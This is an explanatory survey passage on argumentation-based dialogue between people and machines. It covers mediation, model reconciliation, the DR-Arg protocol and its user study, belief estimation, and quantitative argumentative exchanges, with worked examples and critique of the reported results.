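### A mediator who owns a screwdriver

Two agents can be stuck because each has a good counterargument and neither knows anything that would answer the other's. Trescak, Sierra and colleagues (2014), in *Dispute Resolution Using Argumentation-Based Mediation*, add a mediator with its own knowledge and resources. In their example, one agent wants to hang a picture and another wants to hang a mirror:

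| | Has | Knows |
|---|---|---|
| Picture-hanger | picture, hammer, screw | a hammer and nail will hang a picture |
| Mirror-hanger | mirror, nail | a hammer and nail will hang a mirror |
| Mediator | screwdriver | a screw and screwdriver will also hang a mirror |

The picture-hanger argues that it should have the nail because it needs it for the picture. The mirror-hanger replies that it needs the nail for the mirror. If the mirror-hanger then asks for the hammer, it gets a similar refusal. The two agents conflict over what they intend to do with a single nail. A consistency check on their beliefs about who owns what and how to hang things would not detect this conflict, because those beliefs are consistent.

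The mediation runs in rounds:

1. Each agent can give the mediator information or offer it resources.
2. The mediator adds these to its own and tries to construct a solution. If it finds none and has learned nothing new, the mediation fails.
3. The mediator proposes its solution to both agents. If both accept, the dispute is over.
4. If both reject it, the mediator records their reasons and starts another round.
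5. If only one rejects it, the agents negotiate over a modified version. If that fails too, the mediator records why and starts another round.

In the first round, the agents state only their goals, and the mediator finds no solution. The agents then disclose what they have. An agent may prefer to do this gradually, starting with what it values least. Here the screw has a value of 0, and the picture, mirror, hammer and nail each have a value of 1.

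The mediator can now construct three arguments. The first two are that the mirror-hanger should ask the picture-hanger for the screw and the mediator for the screwdriver, because it can use them to hang the mirror. The third is that the picture-hanger should ask the mirror-hanger for the nail. This request would have failed earlier, but the mirror-hanger no longer has a counterargument because it has another way to hang its mirror, so both agents get what they wanted.

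Neither agent could have worked this out alone, since neither knew that a screw would do or had a screwdriver. (In the 1998 example that Trescak and colleagues adapted, the agents had everything they needed between them.)

The solution depends on agents that believe whatever the mediator tells them and give away anything they don't need when asked, and on a mediator willing to part with all its possessions. All three must also use terms the same way. Trescak and colleagues define an argument much as Besnard and Hunter do and take the rest of their argumentation system from the 1998 work. They report no experiments, and their algorithm doesn't specify a general method for the mediator to construct a solution.

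The system is less helpful when the dispute is about a fact. When the mediator combines the machine's information with the person's, it uses a *belief revision operator* to remove contradictions, but the algorithm doesn't specify which of the conflicting statements the operator should remove. In the delivery dispute, the choice of operator could therefore determine whether the mediator assumes there is a strike, before anyone has proposed a solution.

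A mediator might still help by contributing new information, such as that the strike ended at noon. It might also offer to send a courier. The person would then get the parcel, which would end the dispute without anyone finding out whether the machine's prediction was right.

Trescak and colleagues also describe mediation programs that look for a settlement both sides prefer, which doesn't require arguments. AutoMed offers complete settlements, while AniMed builds them part by part. Family_Winner tries to change the parties' initial preferences until they can agree.

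### Systems from 2025 and 2026

In *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) present a web prototype for medical experts who have different knowledge and need to agree on a recommendation. They report that it met the experts' needs for collaboration in a formative user study.

In an invented example, a psychologist thinks a tired patient is depressed. An endocrinologist suspects an underactive thyroid and points out that the patient lacks the headaches and back pain common in depression. The psychologist concedes, and they discuss which blood tests to order. When the others want to close the discussion, the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to a proposal for one more test. The endocrinologist considers the test unnecessary, and the psychologist drops the matter.

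Shaheen and colleagues base their system on informal logic. It has formal rules for the dialogue, but it doesn't use formal counterarguments to settle disagreements. Instead, the experts themselves judge whether an objection succeeds. The system is also meant for joint inquiry, so it doesn't show how well such rules work between opponents.

Debates between language models often borrow only the vocabulary of formal argumentation. They may run for a fixed number of rounds, after which a vote or another model picks the answer. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, object that stopping after a fixed number of rounds has no principled basis, and that a vote or a judge can pick an answer without giving reasons for rejecting the opposing claims.

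Mirsky and colleagues propose using dialogue protocols, with language models extracting the arguments from text. The formal guarantees would hold only if the extracted arguments were accurate and complete, so users should be able to correct them. They also warn against forcing a consensus, because people can legitimately rank values differently and a single recommendation for several people can hide whose priorities prevailed.

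## DR-Arg: explaining a machine's decision to a person who disagrees

Sometimes a person wants to understand a machine's decision but doesn't need to agree with it. Someone waiting for a parcel can ask the machine why it predicts delivery today, follow its reasoning, and still think a strike will stop the van. Vasileiou and colleagues designed a dialogue system called DR-Arg for such conversations. DR stands for "dialectical reconciliation", and an earlier version was called DR-HAI. DR-Arg uses joint inconsistency to decide what counts as a counterargument.

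### Model reconciliation

DR-Arg grew out of a method for robots to explain their plans. Earlier planners explained a plan using their own model of the task, which describes the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and does. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy, because the listener may have a different model. The paper instead proposes *model reconciliation*, which explains a plan by changing the listener's model until the plan makes sense in it.

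The Fetch robot, for example, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. A person who doesn't know this expects the robot to pick up a block, move, and put the block down, and will wonder why it tucks in its arm before moving. The robot looks for the smallest change to the person's model that makes its plan the best one available. Here it only has to tell the person that moving requires a tucked arm.

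The smallest change to the person's model can stop justifying the plan once the person learns more. Fetch also has to crouch before it moves, and tucking in its arm makes it crouch. If the person later learns that Fetch must crouch, but not that tucking in its arm does this, the plan looks wrong again because it has no separate crouching step. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning the remaining differences between the models can't undo it. An explanation that lists every difference avoids this problem but may be far too long to follow.

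The method can also explain to people why a planning problem has no solution, as in Sarwar's *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2025).

*On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation* (2020) replaces the planning models with two knowledge bases. The machine's base entails a formula that the person's base doesn't, and a program looks for a small part of the machine's base that would make the formula follow for the person too. The person may also have to give up some formulas. In an example from *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024), the person holds ¬a and ¬a∨b, and the machine has to explain b. Its explanation adds a and retracts ¬a, after which b follows. Conflicts are always resolved by removing the person's old formulas. The update rule in *On the Relationship Between KR Approaches for Explainable Planning* (2020)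 allows the removal of anything except the explanation.

In the delivery example, the machine would add its three formulas about the road, the gauge and the parcel, and the person would lose either s (there is a strike) or s→¬r (a strike stops the parcel).

To compute such an explanation, the machine has to know the person's model in advance. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would have to learn this model in practice, but they assume it is available. The usual methods also deliver the whole explanation at once. In DR-Arg, the machine starts out knowing nothing about the person's base. It explains its decision step by step, using the person's questions and objections to find out what it needs to explain.

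### Counterarguments between two bases

Joint inconsistency is symmetric, so whenever one argument counts against another, the reverse is also true. It also ignores what the arguments claim. Let a mean that the library is open and b that the café is open. One person argues

⟨{a}, a⟩

and another argues

⟨{¬a∧b}, b⟩

The other person concludes that the café is open from the premises that the library is shut and the café is open. This counts as a counterargument, although the library and the café could both be open. It isn't a defeater in Besnard and Hunter's sense, because the café being open (b) doesn't contradict the library being open (a). It would be a baffling reply, since someone who says that the library is open would hear only that the café is open.

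A program can repair such replies by turning them into canonical undercuts, whose claim is that the premises under attack are not all true and whose own premises include no unnecessary formulas. In the café example, no premise needs to be removed, and the repaired argument is ⟨{¬a∧b}, ¬a⟩, whose claim is that the library is shut. If the other person had held ¬a and b as separate formulas and argued for ¬a∧b, the program would also have removed b.

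In DR-Arg, an agent may object when it has a counterargument. The system never builds an argument graph or selects an extension, so the contradictory extensions that symmetric attacks can produce don't arise directly. Instead, the update of the person's knowledge base after the dialogue determines which beliefs survive a conflict.

### Four moves and an example

The person opens the dialogue by asking about one of the machine's conclusions. After that, the agents take turns and choose from four moves:

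- *Query*: the person asks why the machine holds one of the premises it has used. The person can't already have asked about that premise, and their base can't entail it.
- *Support*: the machine answers a query it has just received with an argument it hasn't given before.
- *Refute*: either agent objects to a premise or claim in one of the other's arguments, using a new counterargument.
- *Understand*: an agent has no other move left. The dialogue ends when the person makes this move.

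An agent can use premises from the other's commitment store when it refutes. The person prefers refuting to querying, the machine prefers supporting to refuting, and both give shorter arguments first. In DR-HAI, the last move was "agree to disagree", which makes it clearer that the person doesn't have to accept the decision.

Vasileiou and colleagues illustrate the protocol with these two bases:

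- machine: {a, b, a∧b→c, d, d→¬e, f, f→d}
- person: {e, e→¬c, g, g∧a→¬f}

They leave the letters uninterpreted, but the bases could describe a dispute about a museum tour. Let a mean that a guide is in the gallery, b that the group has arrived, and c that the tour goes ahead. Let d mean that tickets are on sale, e that the museum is closed, f that a guide is at the ticket desk, and g that there is only one guide. The dialogue then runs as follows:

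| Move | Type | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | query | The person asks why the tour goes ahead. |
| 2 | support | The machine cites the guide in the gallery and the arrival of the group. |
| 3 | refute | The person objects that the museum is closed, so there is no tour. |
| 4 | refute | The machine replies that tickets are on sale, so the museum isn't closed. |
| 5 | query | The person asks why the machine thinks that tickets are on sale. |
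| 6 | support | The machine says that a guide is at the ticket desk, which means that tickets are on sale. |
| 7 | refute | The person objects that there is only one guide, who is in the gallery according to the machine, so nobody is at the desk. |
| 8 | understand | The machine has nothing to add. |
| 9 | understand | The person ends the dialogue. |

Move 7 combines the person's own premises with one that the machine disclosed in move 2.

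Read literally, the rules don't let the dialogue stop here, because agents may make the "understand" move only when they have no other move, and both agents still have one. The machine could answer move 7 with ⟨{f}, f⟩, which states that a guide is at the desk, because it hasn't used that argument yet. The person could ask why the machine thinks that a guide is in the gallery. An implementation therefore needs slightly stricter rules to reproduce the example.

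If the topic is the parcel, the person can object that there is a strike but not that the gauge is faulty, because that is not a counterargument under this definition. They can ask why the machine thinks the gauge reads full, and it will answer that the gauge reads full.

### Why every dialogue succeeds

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every DR-Arg dialogue ends. An agent always has a move, because "understand" becomes available when the others run out. The others do run out, because the bases are finite and the agents can't repeat themselves. (Every claim has endlessly many equivalent wordings, so the proof also needs a rule that rewording an argument doesn't make it new.)

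They also prove that every dialogue that ends is *successful*, which means that the person's base entails the topic once the person has updated it. The update works like this:

1. Take the machine's most recent argument and add its premises to the person's base.
2. If the result is inconsistent, remove a minimal set of the person's original formulas to make it consistent.
3. If the base doesn't yet entail the topic, continue with the machine's next most recent argument.

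The proof is short. The machine's base entails the topic, so the machine has an argument for the topic, which it will have stated in reply to the person's question. Once the person's base contains the premises of this argument, it entails the topic as well.

The proof uses only the machine's first answer, so the theorem would still hold if the person said nothing after the opening question. Unlike a persuader in the protocols of Parsons and colleagues, a machine in DR-Arg can't fail.

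The museum example shows how strong the update is. The person made the last objection, and the machine didn't answer it. Yet in the paper's version of the update, the person accepts that a guide is in the gallery and a guide is at the desk, still believes there is only one guide, and gives up the rule that this guide can't be in both places.

In the delivery example, the person adds p, q and p∧q→r and drops either the claim that there is a strike or the rule about strikes, since the definition allows either. This would be alarming if the base contained the person's own beliefs, because someone who can see the picket line from their window would come to believe that the parcel arrives today just because the machine gave its reasons.

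Vasileiou and colleagues reply that the person's base represents what the person thinks the machine knows, so the person has no reason to resist new information about it. This fits the tradition they build on. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) also describes model reconciliation as correcting a person's estimate of the robot's model. On this reading, a person who drops s no longer thinks the machine knows of a strike, but can still believe there is one.

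The reply deals with the worry about forced agreement, but the updated base still misdescribes the machine, and the dialogue counts as successful anyway. Suppose the person drops s and keeps s→¬r. The base now entails that the parcel arrives and that a strike would prevent this, so it also entails that there is no strike. The person would think that the machine has ruled out a strike, when its base contains nothing about strikes. The update also leaves t in place, so the person would think that the machine has taken the faulty gauge into account and still predicts that the parcel will arrive. The prediction would then look better informed than it is, which an explanation ought to prevent.

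The reply also fits badly with refuting. People who object that the depot is on strike are normally stating their own belief, not guessing at the machine's. A more realistic system would give the person two knowledge bases, one for their own beliefs and one for what they think the machine believes. They could then argue from the first while updating only the second.

### Measuring understanding

Since success is guaranteed, it can't show whether one dialogue is better than another. Vasileiou and colleagues therefore estimate the person's understanding by how similar the two bases are after the update. For two sets X and Y, they measure overlap as

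2|X∩Y| / (|X|+|Y|)

which is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. They calculate this for the formulas in the two bases, and again for the letters and negated letters that each base entails, and then take a weighted average. Their examples weight the two halves equally.

The similarity in the museum example rises from 0 to 0.90. Vasileiou and colleagues compare this with a single explanation, which adds the three premises of move 2 and retracts the claim that the museum is closed. They report a similarity of 0.50 for that explanation, but it is 0.56 if one also counts the updated base's entailment that the museum isn't closed.

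The comparison favours the dialogue because the single explanation explains only why the tour goes ahead, while the dialogue also explains why tickets are on sale. By the end of the dialogue, the machine has sent all seven formulas in its base. The single-explanation method is designed to send as little as possible, so a measure that rewards quantity puts it at a disadvantage.

The measure is also rather insensitive to serious mistakes. In the delivery example, the similarity rises from 0 to 0.75 whether the person drops the strike or the rule about strikes. It would have been 0.86 if the person hadn't also wrongly thought the machine knew about the faulty gauge.

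### Simulated dialogues

Vasileiou and colleagues tested DR-Arg on randomly generated bases of 200 to 800,000 formulas. To create disagreement, they added formulas that conflict with the machine's to the person's base, up to 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the size of the machine's base. They then added some of the machine's own formulas so that the two bases overlapped. They averaged five runs for each of the 64 combinations of 16 sizes and four levels of conflict.

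The table shows some of the results. The last two columns give the increase in similarity from the dialogue and from a single explanation.

| Formulas | Conflict | Moves | Seconds | Dialogue | Single explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20% | 21 | 0.05 | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 5 | 0.5 | 0.53% | 0.83% |
| 20,000 | 40% | 9 | 21.7 | 0.10% | 0.75% |
| 60,000 | 80% | 120 | 141.5 | 44.9% | 21.3% |
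| 800,000 | 20% | 402 | 739 | 38.0% | 21.9% |
| 800,000 | 80% | 556 | 863 | 67.6% | 37.8% |

Vasileiou and colleagues write that the dialogue "consistently outperformed" the single explanation, and it did so in 62 of the 64 settings. The two exceptions in the table were both short dialogues, with two and four updates to the person's base.

The largest gains come from dialogues that no person would sit through, such as the one with 556 moves, which made 287 updates. The simulated person absorbs every premise perfectly, and the reported times exclude communication. The simulations do show that a program can find the arguments quickly enough for knowledge bases of a few thousand formulas, where most whole dialogues took less than ten seconds of computing.

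### A study with a disconnected robot

For the more interesting test, Vasileiou and colleagues recruited 100 people online, of whom 97 finished. All had at least an undergraduate education, and they could earn a bonus for correct answers.

The participants imagined they had bought a cleaning robot called Roomie a month earlier and were setting it up. A red icon indicated that Roomie was disconnected from the internet. But the app showed its status as "connected", the cable was firmly in place, and a flashing light next to the internet port suggested that the port was in use. The participants then asked Roomie why it was disconnected.

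One group received a single explanation, which a program computed on the assumption that they believed the introduction. The other group used DR-Arg and could respond to Roomie's answers by choosing from four prewritten questions, which served as counterarguments. They could stop at any time.

Afterwards, everyone answered four multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were that a hardware lock had cut off the connection, that the licence had expired, that the light was flashing because the battery was low, and that the app was out of date. Participants also rated their satisfaction.

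| Group | People | Comprehension (out of 4) | Satisfaction (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single explanation | 49 | 0.30 | 2.94 |
| DR-Arg | 48 | 2.60 | 3.57 |
| – asked one question | 11 | 1.18 | 3.09 |
| – asked more than one | 37 | 3.02 | 3.74 |

The differences between the two main groups were statistically significant, and a gap of 2.3 points out of 4 is very large. But the single-explanation group's score of 0.30 looks oddly low, because each question had four options and people who guessed at random would average 1.0. The introduction had probably steered the group towards wrong answers. For example, one of the wrong options for the flashing light was that the port was in use.

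That suggests the group never learned most of the answers. Vasileiou and colleagues say that its members received only the information selected using Roomie's assumed model of them. The study therefore compares people who could get the relevant facts with people who mostly couldn't, and doesn't show that a dialogue teaches better than a text with the same content. Researchers could test that by giving one group all of Roomie's answers on a single page and letting the other group ask for them.

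The subgroups don't settle the matter either, because participants chose how many questions to ask. Those who asked more may have been more careful or more interested in the bonus. The 11 who asked only one question scored close to chance.

Even so, the result shows a weakness of single explanations, since they depend on the program guessing correctly what a person doesn't know. A person who can ask "but why does the app say it's connected?" doesn't depend on that guess. Satisfaction is harder to interpret because one of the three ratings was whether participants would have liked to ask more questions, and the single-explanation group couldn't ask any.

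The study also didn't test whether DR-Arg can detect an objection that people come up with themselves. Because the questions were prewritten, nobody had to translate an objection from ordinary language into formulas or work out which of the machine's premises it contradicted.

### Estimating what the person believes

DR-Arg gives the same arguments in the same order to everyone who makes the same moves. A machine that could estimate a person's beliefs during the conversation could choose its arguments better. *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2024) represents such an estimate as a probability distribution over all assignments of true and false to the letters. At the start, every assignment is equally likely.

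After each argument A, the machine asks how confident the person is in it and converts the answer into a probability c. It then changes the probability P(v) of each assignment v:

- c × P(v) / P(A), if v makes A's support true
- (1 − c) × P(v) / (1 − P(A)), if it doesn't

Here P(A) is the total probability, before the update, of all the assignments that make the support true. The update sets this total to c and leaves the relative probabilities within each group unchanged.

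The DR-Arg example uses two propositional letters, which we can read as statements about a venue. The machine argues that the venue has a kitchen and that a venue with a kitchen can serve lunch, so this venue can serve lunch. The person's confidence in this converts to 0.62. The person then replies, with a probability of 0.9, that there is no kitchen.

| Assignment | Start | After the machine's argument | After the person's reply |
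|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen, lunch | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.083 |
| kitchen, no lunch | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.017 |
| no kitchen, lunch | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |
| no kitchen, no lunch | 0.25 | 0.127 | 0.45 |

The probability that the venue can serve lunch rises from 0.5 to 0.75, then falls to 0.53. This seems right, because the reply removes the reason to expect lunch but gives no reason to expect that there won't be any.

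The same method doesn't help with the faulty gauge. If all 32 assignments in the delivery example start out equally likely, t is independent of the other letters, so learning that the gauge is faulty doesn't change the probability of an arrival. A different starting distribution could link faulty gauges to missing parcels, but somebody would have to supply it. The number of assignments also doubles with every letter, so a base with 50 letters has more than a quadrillion.

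Psychologists have found that people tend to overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones, so Tang and colleagues use a curve to convert a person's stated confidence into a probability. *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh, 2025) describes a later version called Persona, in which each person has their own curve with two adjustable parameters. With one setting, a stated confidence of 0.6 becomes a probability of 0.67.

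The researchers tested both versions in conversations about whether a fictional venue, Luminara Gardens, would suit a company event. Participants rated the assistant's arguments, chose counterarguments from a list, and ranked four views of the venue by how likely they found them. The program ranked the same views using its estimate of the person, and the researchers compared the two rankings.

With the 2024 version and 143 people, 55% of the rank correlations were at least 0.75, compared with 46% to 50% for simpler methods. For rankings of four items without ties, a correlation that high means that the rankings are identical or differ only by a swap of two adjacent items. Random rankings would match this closely one time in six, so the estimate is clearly better than chance but only modestly better than the simpler methods.

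The 2025 study kept data from 184 people. In every round, Persona predicted the rankings significantly better than two methods based on earlier work by Hunter. In rounds two to four, but not in round five, it also did significantly better than two other versions of itself, one with a single curve for everybody and one with no curve. In predicting which arguments people believed, Persona again beat the version with a single curve, but it was not significantly better than the version with no curve. The basic update rule therefore seems to account for most of Persona's accuracy.

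A person who gives the kitchen argument a confidence of 0.2 may doubt that there is a kitchen, or that a kitchen means lunch. Tang and colleagues point out that the single number doesn't distinguish these doubts. This is a serious limitation for finding disagreements, because the machine can detect that the person disagrees but can't identify which part of the argument they reject.

Some researchers prefer not to estimate people's beliefs. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026), which is about passing on a half-finished task, rejects a model of the recipient as "an unverifiable estimate". Its system instead reconciles reports about the state of the task and tracks the source of each piece of information. For a delivery, who reported the strike would matter more than what the person thinks the machine knows.

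### Letting the person correct the machine

The machine's knowledge base never changes in DR-Arg, so if the person is right about the strike, the machine will still explain the same mistaken prediction to the next customer.

Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, let the user and the robot correct each other. Their wheelchair-mounted robot arm helps people with motor impairments. A user might ask why it can't grasp the greenish cup. A language model picks out the object and the action from the question and compares them with what the robot has stored. It checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether a condition for the action is missing.

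The robot might then explain that it can't open a drawer because it believes the drawer is already open. If the user answers that the drawer is closed, the robot overwrites its belief. If the user says there is an object the robot hasn't located, a model that can interpret images checks the camera picture and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the robot adds the object anyway and asks the user to guide the arm towards it.

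Besch and colleagues tested this on 40 recorded situations, with three runs each. The explanations were correct in all cases where the robot had failed to locate an object, and in 78.8% of cases where a condition for the action was missing. Suggestions for fixing a problem were correct in 78.1%. Some errors came from the robot's labels, such as its name for the kitchen cabinet, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes interpreted as a bag. Adding a small dictionary of such terms raised the accuracy for missing conditions from 78.8% to 92.4%. Besch and colleagues haven't yet run a user study.

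DR-Arg always updates in favor of the machine's premises, while the system here usually favors the user's. Favoring the user is reasonable when the disagreement is about a drawer the user can see, and the user also controls the arm. It would be riskier for a strike the user had only heard about. Neither system weighs the evidence on both sides before deciding whose belief should change.

Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues (2026), who include three of DR-Arg's designers, have since argued in *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* that people should be able to change a machine's decision by adding arguments, with a solver working out the consequences. They admit that nobody knows yet whether checking a machine's arguments takes longer than deciding alone, or whether the resulting decisions contain fewer errors.

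In DR-Arg's medical example, a program recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A doctor adds that the patient has a contraindication and marks this as an attack on the argument about the drug's effectiveness, which can change the recommendation. A test for joint inconsistency would miss this objection unless somebody added a further premise, because a drug can be effective against a condition and still be wrong for the patient. DR-Arg detects the objection only because the doctor marks the attack manually.

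## Argumentative exchanges: disagreement about the strength of arguments

In DR-Arg, an agent can object only if its premises are inconsistent with the other side's. But people also disagree when they accept the same facts. One person recommends a film because the cast is good, and another advises against it because the plot is weak. The cast can be good and the plot weak, so a solver would find no conflict.

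*Interactive Explanations by Conflict Resolution via Argumentative Exchanges* (Rago, Li and Toni, 2023) represents such disputes with numbers. In its opening example, a review aggregator recommends a film, and a user disputes the recommendation or the reasons for it.

### Arguments with strengths

A *quantitative bipolar argument graph* consists of a finite set of arguments, the attacks and supports between them, and a starting strength for each argument, usually from 0 to 1. An argument can be a single sentence. A rule computes each argument's final strength from its starting strength and the final strengths of its attackers and supporters.

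One such rule, DF-QuAD, works in two steps:

1. Combine the attackers' strengths v₁, …, vₙ into v⁻ = 1 − (1 − v₁) × … × (1 − vₙ), or 0 if there are no attackers. Combine the supporters' strengths into v⁺ in the same way.
2. Let v₀ be the starting strength. If v⁻ ≥ v⁺, the final strength is v₀ − v₀ × (v⁻ − v⁺). Otherwise it is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × (v⁺ − v⁻).

If the two sides are equally strong, the argument keeps its starting strength.

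Suppose the machine and the person both know three arguments about the delivery. The disputed argument, e, is that the parcel arrives today. Argument b is that the van will get through because the road is open and the gauge reads full, and it supports e. Argument s is that the depot is on strike, and it attacks e.

| | Machine | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Starting strength of e | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Starting strength of b | 0.8 | 0.4 |
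| Starting strength of s | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Final strength of e | 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |

An agent's *stance* on an argument is positive if the final strength is above 0.5, neutral if it is exactly 0.5, and negative if it is below. (Agents may also use other scales and thresholds.) Two agents are in conflict if their stances on the disputed argument differ, as they do here. They can conflict even if the machine accepts that there is a strike, because it may think that strikes rarely stop parcels.

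This definition is coarse, since strengths of 0.49 and 0.51 conflict but 0.51 and 0.99 don't. Rago and colleagues chose three categories for simplicity and left finer ones to future work.

### How an exchange proceeds

Each agent has a private graph, and the shared graph initially contains only the disputed argument. The agents then add attacks and supports from their private graphs, along with any new arguments these involve. The other agents copy the additions into their own graphs and choose a starting strength for each argument that is new to them. Rago and colleagues call these starting strengths "biases" and suggest they could reflect trust in the agent that added the argument.

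Agents tell each other their stances on the disputed argument but keep their strengths private. They can't withdraw or repeat a contribution, or change the starting strength of an argument they already know. The conflict is resolved when all the stances agree. It stays unresolved if the agents stop contributing before then.

No exchange can resolve the conflict in the table, because both agents already know all three arguments and their starting strengths are fixed.

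But the person could add a new argument t, that the gauge is faulty, to attack b. If the machine gives t a starting strength of 0.6, b falls from 0.8 to 0.32 and e falls to 0.51, so the machine's stance stays positive. If it gives t a strength of 0.9, e falls to 0.39, which resolves the conflict.

If the strike is off and the machine is certain that the gauge is faulty, b falls to 0 and e returns to 0.5, as it should with an undercutting defeater.

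### Choosing what to say

The strongest argument isn't always the most persuasive. Rago and colleagues show this with an abstract example, which we can read as a dispute about whether a film is worth seeing:

| Argument | Role | Machine's starting strength | Person's starting strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: the film is worth seeing | disputed | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| a: the plot is weak | attacks e | 0.8 | 0.8 |
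| b: the cast is good | supports e | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| c: reviewers complain about the plot | supports a | 0.6 | unknown to the person |
| d: the plot has a clever twist | attacks a | unknown to the machine | 0.6 |
| f: the lead actor won an award | supports b | unknown to the machine | 0.5 |

The final strength of e is 0.336 for the machine and 0.712 for the person. The machine mentions the weak plot, the person mentions the cast, and the machine adds the reviewers' complaints. The person gives these complaints a strength of only 0.2 and still likes the film.

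The person can now mention the twist or the award. The twist is the stronger argument, but even if the machine gives it the same strength as the person does, e rises only to 0.42, because the twist and the complaints cancel out. The award raises e to 0.546, which resolves the conflict.

Rago and colleagues define three ways to choose contributions:

- A *shallow* agent gives its strongest direct reasons for or against the disputed argument all at once, up to a fixed number, like a conventional one-off explanation.
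- A *greedy* agent adds its strongest argument that helps its side, anywhere in the graph. Here it would choose the twist.
- A *counterfactual* agent applies its own strengths to the shared graph and adds whatever would change the disputed argument most. In the example, the person calculates a gain of 0.24 from the award and 0.216 from the twist.

### Who decides what counts as an attack

Rago and colleagues assume that two agents who know the same two arguments agree on whether one attacks or supports the other. For example, such agents can disagree about how much a strike matters, but not about whether it counts against an arrival.

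Under Besnard and Hunter's definitions, attacks follow from premises and claims, so anyone can check them. In argumentative exchanges, a person specifies the attacks directly. This makes the faulty gauge easy to include, because the person doesn't first need to write a rule or a normality assumption. But it also lets the person attack b with "Paris is in France". The machine has to add this attack to its graph, and can only counter it by giving a true sentence a strength near 0. A single number therefore has to express both whether an argument is true and whether it is relevant.

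Weights on the arrows would separate the two. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) uses such weights to let people with different outlooks contest a result. The person could then accept that the gauge reads full but lower the weight of the arrow from that reading to the arrival, which is close to Pollock's undercutting defeater.

A different approach derives the arrows from the arguments' content. *A Methodology for Incompleteness-Tolerant and Modular Gradual Semantics for Argumentative Statement Graphs* (2024) writes arguments as premise–claim pairs and doesn't require the premise to entail the claim, so an argument can leave some premises unstated. In its examples, an argument attacks another if its claim negates the other's premise. This rule again misses the gauge objection, because "the gauge is faulty" doesn't negate "the gauge reads full".

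*Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) drops the assumption of shared attacks. In its example, one agent wants to eat at a pizzeria because it is highly recommended. The other objects that the pizza has pineapple. The first likes pineapple, so it adds the objection to its own graph as a support, and the conflict remains.

The agents in the experiments are all neural networks, and they argue over photographs of animals and human faces. One argues for the class that an image classifier predicts and the other for the runner-up. When an agent learns a new image feature, it treats the feature as an attack if it lowers the agent's own confidence in the predicted class, and as a support otherwise.

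### What the exchanges guarantee

Every exchange stays on topic, since each argument must connect to the disputed one and the arrows can't form cycles. Rago and colleagues also prove *contributor irrelevance*, which means that if two exchanges start from the same private graphs and end with the same shared graph, each agent's final stance is the same in both, regardless of who spoke or in what order.

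The proof compares the arguments and arrows but not the starting strengths that agents give to new arguments. An agent that trusts the depot more than a neighbour will give a report of the strike more strength if it comes from the depot. The property therefore holds only if these strengths don't depend on the speaker or the timing. The order of contributions can also affect which arguments come up, because an exchange stops once the agents' stances agree.

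Two more properties concern what an observer can learn from the shared graph. An argument is *pro* if some path from it to the disputed argument contains an even number of attacks, and *con* if some path contains an odd number. For example, an argument that attacks an attacker of the disputed argument is pro.

- *Resolution representation*: the exchange is resolved, and the graph contains a pro argument if any agent's stance rose and a con argument if any agent's stance fell. Every resolved exchange has this property if all agents use DF-QuAD.
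- *Conflict representation*: the exchange is unresolved, and the graph contains both pro and con arguments. Every unresolved exchange has this property if both agents are greedy and each contributes something. The same is true of counterfactual agents that use DF-QuAD.

Conflict representation can fail if an agent says nothing and gives every new argument the lowest strength. An observer then sees that the agent remains unconvinced, but sees only the other side's reasons.

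### Simulated exchanges

Rago and colleagues tested the three behaviours in simulations, in which a program played both the person and the machine. For each exchange, they generated a random graph of 30 arguments, with half of the arrows as attacks and half as supports. Each agent received 15 of these arguments, random starting strengths, and one of four rules for computing final strengths. They repeated this until the two agents' stances differed, and ran 1,000 exchanges for each setting.

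The simulated person gave new arguments random strengths, which the researchers lowered by a fixed amount to imitate confirmation bias. The machine gave all new arguments the same strength.

When a shallow machine talked to a silent person without confirmation bias, one argument resolved 5.4% of conflicts and four arguments resolved 13.9%. A fifth argument didn't help. With the person's argument strengths lowered by 0.4, four arguments resolved 5.3%.

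The table shows results with the person's strengths lowered by 0.2. The last two columns combine the reported resolution rate with the share of resolved exchanges in which the person adopted the machine's original stance.

| Machine | Person | Machine's strength for new arguments | Resolved | Machine's view prevails | Person's view prevails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shallow, four arguments | silent | – | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0% |
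| greedy | counterfactual | 0 | 18.8% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| greedy | counterfactual | 0.5 | 42.2% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| greedy | counterfactual | 1 | 55.5% | 11.3% | 44.2% |
| counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.5 | 48.4% | 20.1% | 28.3% |

A more credulous machine, which Rago and colleagues call naive, resolves more conflicts, but only because it gives in more often. In the last row, the counterfactual machine persuades the person more often than the greedy one does and gives in about as often. But only half of its contributions were the ones that would have moved the person most, because it has to estimate the strengths the person assigns to arguments from its own.

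These exchanges can fail, unlike DR-Arg's dialogues, which succeed by definition. Most of the exchanges failed in all but one of the settings. The simulations used random arguments with no content, so they can't show whether the agents agreed on the right answer.

### Evidence from people

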